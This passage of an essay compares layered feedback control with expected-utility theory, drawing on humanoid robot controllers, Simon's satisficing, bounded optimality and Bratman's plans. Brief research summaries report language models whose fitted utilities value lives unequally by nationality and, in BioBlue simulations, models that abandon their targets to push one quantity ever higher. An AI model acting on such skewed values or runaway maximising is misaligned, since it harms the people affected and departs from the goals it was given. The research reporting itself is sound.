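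Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a third network added below these two. It has 10 million parameters, runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced while tracking the joint positions that the motor network requests. This is close to layered control in Powers's sense, because a requested joint position is a reference. The summary that the top network sends is harder to classify, since it needn't be a target value for anything the motor network senses. Figure reports that the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions. This is the company's own account, and one successful run isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

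NVIDIA's model for humanoids, described in *GR00T N1* (2025), has a similar pair of networks:

| System | Slow part, updates per second | Fast part, commands per second |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7–9 | 200 |
| Helix 02 | not stated | 200 for joint targets, 1,000 for balance |
| GR00T N1 | 10 | 120 |

These figures come from the developers, and a high command rate doesn't always mean a fast feedback loop. GR00T N1 produces its commands in batches of 16. At 120 commands per second, a batch lasts 0.13 seconds, and the later commands in it can't take account of anything the cameras have seen since the robot computed it. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* timed a successor on a computer designed for robots. One full pass took 126 milliseconds, or 105 with compiled code, which allows 8 to 9.5 new batches a second. Without compilation, the "fast" action part took 68 milliseconds per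 pass, longer than the vision-language part's 48, and it was fast only in the number of commands it produced per pass.

NVIDIA has kept changing the design. It says GR00T N1.6 uses a reasoning model to break an instruction into steps. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* reported that the company previewed GR00T N2, with a new "world action model" architecture, at its 2026 conference.

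Designs that run everything at one speed have partly caught up with layered ones. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary computation from a model the size of π0, whose vision-language and action parts normally run together as one network. The model could then process 30 camera frames a second on one consumer graphics card, with trajectories of up to 480 points a second. Their robot caught a falling pen in every trial, reacting in under 200 milliseconds, the time a pen takes to fall about 20 cm. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained to think and act at the same time, though this is a developer's description, not a measurement of speed.

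So a single model can now match or exceed the two-speed designs in commands per second. It takes in new images 30 times a second, which is faster than Helix's planner, slower than Helix's motor network, and much slower than the network that keeps Helix 02 upright. These reports use different robots and tasks, so they don't show which design works better. Fast single models also tend to gain layers outside the network. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), the model puts its planned movements in a buffer, and a separate process sends them to the robot at a steady rate, so the robot doesn't have to pause while the model computes. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) smooths and re-times the model's trajectory before a second computer carries it out.

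This is good evidence that layers are useful with present hardware, where a network that can follow a spoken instruction is too slow to keep a robot balanced. It is much weaker evidence about people and animals. NVIDIA's engineers write that Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking inspired their design, and Figure uses his labels, "System 1" and "System 2", for its networks. When engineers copy a theory of the human mind, the robot's resemblance to the theory isn't independent support for it. The speed limits are also changing, as Ma and colleagues showed, and a designer with a much faster chip might not use a separate motor network.

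Neither network in these robots calculates an expected utility. Figure trained both parts of the original Helix together to reproduce the movements of human operators. GR00T N1 starts each batch of commands as random noise and refines it in four steps into a movement like those in its training data. The training objective is global in that it shapes every layer at once, but it measures resemblance to demonstrations, and the finished robot doesn't use it to compare options.

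### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Language models offer a more direct test of whether one utility function can describe a complex learned system, because an experimenter can ask them thousands of questions. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

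They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistency. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For example, if x has an average of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, and y has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8, the formula gives Φ(0.8), so the model should choose x about 79% of the time.

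The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes were preference cycles, compared with the quarter expected if a model picked the winner of each pair at random. So the largest models' answers, at least in this format, were close to a single ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a gamble's utility equals the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. They included gambles among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with that average. The two were closer in more capable models. This is a harder test than ranking, because the fitted scale comes from how often a model's answers vary rather than from its attitude to gambles. The pattern also held when the model had to supply the probabilities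 itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning.

Other results fit utility maximisation less well. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, a strong tendency that still leaves more than a third of the answers unexplained. GPT-4o also discounted delayed money hyperbolically, so the value it placed on money fell steeply at first and then more gradually as the delay grew. An agent that divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1t for a delay of t months would take $1,000 now over $1,200 in three months, because the $1,200 would be worth only $923 to it. If both payments were two years further away, they would be worth $294 and $324, and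 it would plan to wait for the larger one. Two years later, it would abandon that plan and take the $1,000, which an agent with one fixed utility function wouldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues only offered choices between money now and money later, so they didn't observe such a reversal.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity, and did so better in larger models. As with the monkeys' juice cells, this doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose. Researchers could test that, as in the stimulation experiments, by changing the internal signal for one outcome and checking whether the model's free-form decisions change to match. Mazeika and colleagues instead retrained a small model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Agreement on test questions rose from 73% to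 91%, while the share of open answers that matched the model's highest-utility outcome fell slightly, from 37% to 30%.

### Wording, order and indifference

A model's utilities should stay the same however the question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated strongly across all of these changes. But when the outcomes range from an asteroid strike to a free kayak, the correlation can be strong even if the rankings of similar outcomes often change. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and each wording shifts each utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between two wordings would still be 0.92, but two outcomes whose true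 utilities differ by 0.2 would swap places in about a third of wordings.

Independent studies have found larger effects. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural values language models express vary greatly with how the question is presented. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave a range of models questions from a US census survey. The answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and were close to random once the researchers corrected for this. This shows that a model will answer a forced choice even when it has nothing to report. It doesn't refute the result on preferences, because census questions ask about facts such as age and income, which a language model doesn't have.

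The order of the options also affected the models' answers in *Utility Engineering*. On close questions, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference. Their evidence is that the utility function fits better when answers are averaged over the two orders, which turns such answers into an even split. But averaging would also improve the fit if the habit were a meaningless bias, because it cancels the bias in either case.

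A model that always answers "A" when comparing a kayak with a horse might be indifferent between them, or it might have a preferential gap. Thornley's small improvements could help to tell these apart. If an experimenter added $10 to option B, an indifferent model should switch to B, while one with a gap could go on answering "A". A single question that allows only two answers can't distinguish indifference from a gap, so the finding that larger models have more "complete" preferences means only that they answer more decisively.

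A model's fitted utilities can conflict with its other answers. GPT-4o's utilities imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that its answer to a direct question may contradict this. The utility function summarises one kind of stated preference, so anyone using it to predict what a model will do as an agent has to show that this kind is the relevant one. The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier, which have since been replaced by much more capable ones. It did not measure current systems, but the trend it found with scale is a reason to repeat the tests on them.

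### Holding several quantities in balance

The layered control model suggests testing instead whether a language model can keep several quantities near their targets. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave models simple text simulations in which they had to hold one or more quantities steady, or divide their effort between several goals, over many steps. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they then began to push one quantity ever higher, ignoring the targets and the other goals, and usually didn't recover.

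Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway maximiser, but the language model may simply be continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers. Success wouldn't have favoured layered control either, since Keramati and Gutkin's reward-maximising animals also hold quantities steady. A more informative experiment would apply Powers's test to each quantity, without telling the model about the disturbances. If the experimenter then changed the penalty for each deviation partway through a run, the results would show whether the model adjusts its corrections to match.

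## What counts as rational for an agent with limited means

If a language model lets one quantity move further and further from its target, an experimenter can measure the error, but needs a standard of rationality to call the behaviour irrational. In expected-utility theory, the standard is the best policy, which an agent with limited time and memory usually can't find. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon spent much of his career looking for a standard that such an agent could meet.

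### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that agents simplify their choices by dividing outcomes into those that meet their aspiration level, which are satisfactory, and those that don't. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one, a procedure he later called satisficing. In his example, somebody selling a house waits for an offer of at least $15,000.

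Suppose a seller receives one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to take the third if they refuse the first two. In an appendix, Simon shows how to calculate the best acceptance price for each day, which is the amount the seller can expect from waiting. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $16,250, which is the right acceptance price for the first day. A seller who follows this policy earns $16,953 on average. One who holds out for $15,000 on both of the first two days earns an average of $16,875, only $78 less.

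The rule does less well if the seller picks a poor level. Holding out for $12,000 earns $15,960, and holding out for $19,000 earns $15,855. Simon suggested that people start high and adjust, raising the aspiration level when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering it when they are hard to find. An aspiration level therefore resembles a reference that a slower loop adjusts, except that only a shortfall counts as an error. The seller would be delighted with $25,000, whereas a loop with a reference of $15,000 would treat the extra $10,000 as an error.

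Satisficing also works for agents that can't put everything on one scale. Someone choosing a job may care about salary, climate and prestige but have no fixed rate at which they would trade one for another. They can set a minimum level for each and take the first job that meets all three.

### A forager without a utility function

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how simple an organism could be and still survive. His imaginary organism has limited storage and needs only food. According to *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, it explores when its energy is too low, eats when it finds food, and otherwise rests.

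One version of the organism lives in a branching maze. From each junction, d paths lead onwards, and a fraction p of the junctions have food. The organism sees v moves ahead and can make H moves between meals before it starves. Each move brings dᵛ new junctions into view, and the organism must spot food within H − v moves to reach it in time. The probability that a search ends in starvation is therefore

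(1 − p)^(dᵛ × (H − v))

Suppose one junction in 10,000 has food, ten paths leave each junction, and the organism can make 100 moves between meals. If it sees three moves ahead, its chance of starving in any one search is about 1 in 16,000. If it sees only two, the chance is 38%. *4.3 Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a simulation loosely based on Simon's paper, also shows that vision matters when food is rare, and so does moving in a fairly direct line.

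The organism can see three moves ahead. On average, it spots food after about ten moves and needs three more to reach it. Feeding itself therefore takes up only about an eighth of its time, leaving plenty for finding water or shelter. It can look for whatever is running low without comparing the value of food with the value of water, so Simon concluded that it needs no utility function. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) added two mechanisms for a mind that has many needs but does one thing at a time. One ends the pursuit of a goal, so that no single need takes over, and the other interrupts when something urgent comes up. He thought the second did much of what people usually attribute to emotion.

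This depends on a generous environment. If the organism could make only 20 moves between meals, its chance of starving would be 18% per search, and it would often have to choose between hunger and thirst when both were urgent. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018) makes a similar distinction. An animal with plenty of food can aim to stay above a threshold, but when food is scarce, survival depends on getting food as fast as possible. The paper represents both cases with a utility function that varies with the energy available. Its simulated animals leave a patch of food close to the best time when energy is scarce, but deviate more from that time when energy is abundant.

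### Outcomes and procedures

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals and circumstances, however the agent arrived at it. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. The cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements is a substantively rational choice, and a computer can find it easily. But Simon thought no computer could solve the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of towns, for any realistic number of towns. A theory of rationality for such problems should therefore recommend efficient ways to find good solutions.

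He was too pessimistic about finding the shortest routes. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. He also wrote that every strong club player could beat any chess program, which stopped being true long ago. But chess still supports his argument, because programs beat every human without being able to calculate perfect play. What counts as a good procedure changes with the available algorithms and machines.

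In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than 60 years of research and found that the value of satisficing depends on the problem. When an agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, satisficing usually does worse than optimising. When nobody can list all the outcomes, or when the problem is too big to solve, simple rules can do better than complex ones. Artinger and colleagues point out that Savage himself excluded both kinds of problem from expected-utility theory. His example of a problem whose outcomes nobody can list was planning a picnic.

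### The best program for a machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian keep expected utility as the measure but use it to judge an agent's whole program instead of its separate acts. A given machine can run only certain programs. In a given environment, each program can produce different histories with different probabilities, and so has an expected utility. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected utility. Thinking time needs no separate penalty, because the world keeps changing while the program runs and the histories already include the effects of delay.

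Suppose a robot courier loses one unit of utility for every minute until it finishes its round. The shortest route takes 60 minutes to drive, but the robot's computer needs 20 minutes to find it. Always driving to the nearest remaining address takes no planning and gives a 72-minute route. A third method starts with this 72-minute route and improves it, so that after t minutes of computation the route takes 60 + 12e^(−t/2) minutes to drive.

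| Program | Thinking (minutes) | Driving (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Nearest address | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Improve for 4 minutes | 4 | 61.6 | 65.6 |

The exact calculation finds the best route, but it takes so long that the overall result is the worst. On a computer four times as fast, it would finish in 65 minutes and beat the nearest-address rule, so whether a program is rational can depend on the machine it runs on. A better program than any of these would set off for the nearest address and plan the rest of the route on the way, much as robots with layered control do.

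The best program is usually very hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, on all sufficiently complex problems. They show how to build such a program for tasks with an unknown deadline. It runs a series of programs, each designed for a longer deadline than the last, and keeps the most recent answer ready.

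### Deciding how long to decide

The courier's ideal thinking time is about 3.6 minutes, not 4. Using the exact figure would save 2.4 seconds, so working it out is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. To know whether it will, the courier would have to estimate how long the calculation takes, which also takes time, so each decision about how much to think can lead to another.

In practice the regress stops when the agent follows a rule without asking whether to follow it. The courier loses almost nothing by stopping after 4 minutes every day, because a small error in the stopping time barely changes the total time. But this won't hold in every case. A courier that didn't know how quickly its routes improved might think for 15 minutes and finish in 75, later than if it hadn't thought at all.

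Under bounded optimality, the agent avoids the regress of deciding how to decide, because a designer can choose its program. But the designer also has limited time and so faces the same problem.

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the idea into a method for studying people. The researcher first describes the problem that a mental ability solves, then lists the procedures a brain could plausibly use and the resources each would need. The researcher then works out which procedure has the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumed problem or limits and tries again.

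One application concerns people who estimate a quantity by starting from an initial number and adjusting it too little. If every adjustment takes time, the best procedure stops early and leaves some bias. People should then adjust less when the penalty for taking time is larger, and adjust more when the penalty for errors is larger. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the two penalties separately in experiments published in 2018 and found both effects. Because they set the penalties themselves, they couldn't change them afterwards to fit the behaviour.

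*Embodied Heuristics* argues that economists misread Simon when they turned bounded rationality into optimisation under constraints. Simon acknowledged that one could formally add a cost of computation and calculate when to stop, but he thought the task had changed from describing the best solution to finding a workable procedure for reaching a reasonable one. The courier example supports him, because calculating the ideal time for the courier to stop searching requires already knowing how the routes will improve.

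### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a different account of how limited agents avoid endless deliberation. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that people need intentions as well as beliefs and desires. A person who decides to fly to Boston on Friday stops comparing Boston with other places. The plan is partial, so the choice of airport bus can wait. It also raises new questions, such as how to get to the airport, and rules out conflicting options, such as dinner at home on Friday. Other people can rely on the plan too.

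For Bratman, plans must be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, and an agent who intends an end must settle on the means in time. Plans should also be fairly stable. Suppose a driver could stop at each junction and spend a minute checking for a better route. If there is a 2% chance of finding one that saves ten minutes, the check saves 0.2 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. If the radio reports an accident ahead and the chance rises to 50%, the check saves five minutes on average. A sensible driver keeps to the plan until something like the radio report makes checking worthwhile. The driver will sometimes miss a faster route, but on Bratman's view may still have been rational.

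In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how firmly an agent should stick to its plans, using simulated agents that collected points on a changing grid. Agents that finished each plan before reconsidering did well when the grid changed slowly, but frequent reconsideration worked better when it changed quickly. The right degree of commitment thus depends on the environment, just as the success of Simon's forager depends on how much food there is.

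Both models can accommodate plans. In a layered controller, a plan is a reference that an upper loop holds steady while lower loops move the system towards it. In expected-utility theory, rarely reconsidering a plan can be the best available policy. But the standard statement of the theory doesn't include intentions, because an agent that could compare all its options instantly and without using any resources would have much less use for them.

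### What a control engineer can judge

An engineer can judge a single feedback loop without considering its purpose, by checking that it is stable and accurate and still works when delays or components differ from what the designer expected. For a stack of loops, Powers's theory adds the test that they must not be in chronic conflict, which the two capped loops would fail.

These tests don't show whether the highest references are worth having. Suppose a man wants to drink and also wants to stay sober. The conflict test correctly detects a problem, but he would pass the test by giving up either goal. Stability and accuracy don't show which goal is better either, since they measure only how well he achieves whatever he is aiming for.

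Expected-utility theory does only slightly better. It gives grounds to criticise the man's drinking as a means, for example if he drinks to sleep and sleeps worse. So does a control hierarchy, because a lower reference that increases the error above it is a bad one. If he values drinking for its own sake, neither model gives grounds to criticise it. But expected-utility theory also requires him to say how much sobriety he would give up for how much drink, and to stick to that answer across different choices and gambles. This requirement may expose confusion, but it can't show that his answer is a good one.

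Simon's memoir, *Models of my life 3*, reprints a short story he based on his 1956 model. Its character, Hugo, lives alone in a castle with endless rooms, a few of which contain meals. He searches for food when he is hungry, which takes about three hours a day. One day he finds a table with rye bread, imagines the smell of a white French loaf, and walks on. Soon he wants ripe olives too, and his searches get longer. Simon's rules describe Hugo's behaviour equally well before and after the change, but they don't determine whether he was right to become fussy. A utility function doesn't settle this either, because Hugo's function favours the simple life before the change and the olives after it.

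### Whether judging a controller requires a utility function

A supporter of expected utility can argue that anyone who calls a controller good is already using a utility function. A controller's accuracy, effort and robustness all matter, so judging it overall means weighing them against one another. Those weights, together with the probabilities of disturbances, would amount to an expected utility.

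An engineer can sometimes judge control loops without weighting deviation against effort. In the example for Kalman's theorem, a gain of 1.5 was worse than a gain of 2 whatever the weights. Engineers also commonly write specifications without weights, setting a separate requirement for each quantity and accepting any loop that meets them all, as Simon's job-seeker does with jobs.

The argument is much stronger when neither approach settles the matter. Suppose one thermostat holds the temperature more closely than another but becomes unstable if its sensor slows down slightly. If the extra accuracy adds 1 unit of utility over a winter and instability subtracts 100, the more accurate thermostat is the better choice only if the chance of a slow sensor is below 1%. Without any view of these quantities, a person can only guess which thermostat to choose.

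Supporters of simple rules also need a standard for comparing procedures. Simon judged his forager by its chance of survival, although the forager itself has no utility function. That chance is the expected value of a utility that is 1 if the forager lives and 0 if it dies. Artinger and colleagues judge strategies by measures such as profit or the accuracy of predictions. Simon wrote that we usually need a broader criterion that covers both procedures to decide which is more rational.

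So the argument succeeds against anyone who claims to rank all controllers without a common scale. It doesn't show that the scale must be an expected utility, since an engineer could rank designs by their worst-case performance, as in robust control. It also doesn't show that the controller itself has a utility function, because only the person ranking the controllers needs the scale.

### Whether an unreachable standard can guide anyone

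The main opposing argument is that a rule is useless to an agent that can't follow it. Simon wrote that prescribing the optimal solution is pointless if no procedure can find it with acceptable effort. Telling the courier to take the shortest route doesn't help it find one, and if it takes the instruction literally, it will spend so long searching that it finishes last.

This is a good objection to expected utility as a procedure for every decision, but in simple cases the procedure is easy to follow and people would do better by following it. Simon describes experiments in which people predict a random sequence of two symbols, one of which appears 70% of the time. Most people guess that symbol about 70% of the time and are right on 58% of trials (0.7² + 0.3²). They would be right on 70% if they always guessed the common symbol, which people almost never do even though it doesn't require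 a computer.

An optimum can also be useful to an agent that can't find it. A route that visits every address connects them all, so it can't be shorter than the shortest network of roads connecting them, which a computer can find quickly. If driving each road in that network once would take 56 minutes, the courier knows that its 61.6-minute route is at most 10% longer than the best one. It can decide that this is close enough without knowing the best route.

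But many problems have no such bound, and an agent that is optimal by its own model can still fail badly, as Doyle's regulator did. In such cases, approximating the ideal as closely as possible may be a bad aim, and a wide stability margin is a better guide. Engineers can often check a margin with a short calculation, though for complicated nonlinear systems that too can be impractical.

The objection also applies to bounded optimality, since the best program is usually infeasible to find too. Like ordinary expected utility, bounded optimality is more useful for comparing existing programs than for choosing an agent's next action.

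The objection is strongest where nobody can state the full problem. A family planning a picnic can't list everything that might happen, let alone assign each possibility a probability and a utility, but they can pack a blanket and agree to go home if the weather turns. Expected utility can still help with a part of the problem they can write down, such as whether a 30% chance of rain justifies carrying umbrellas.
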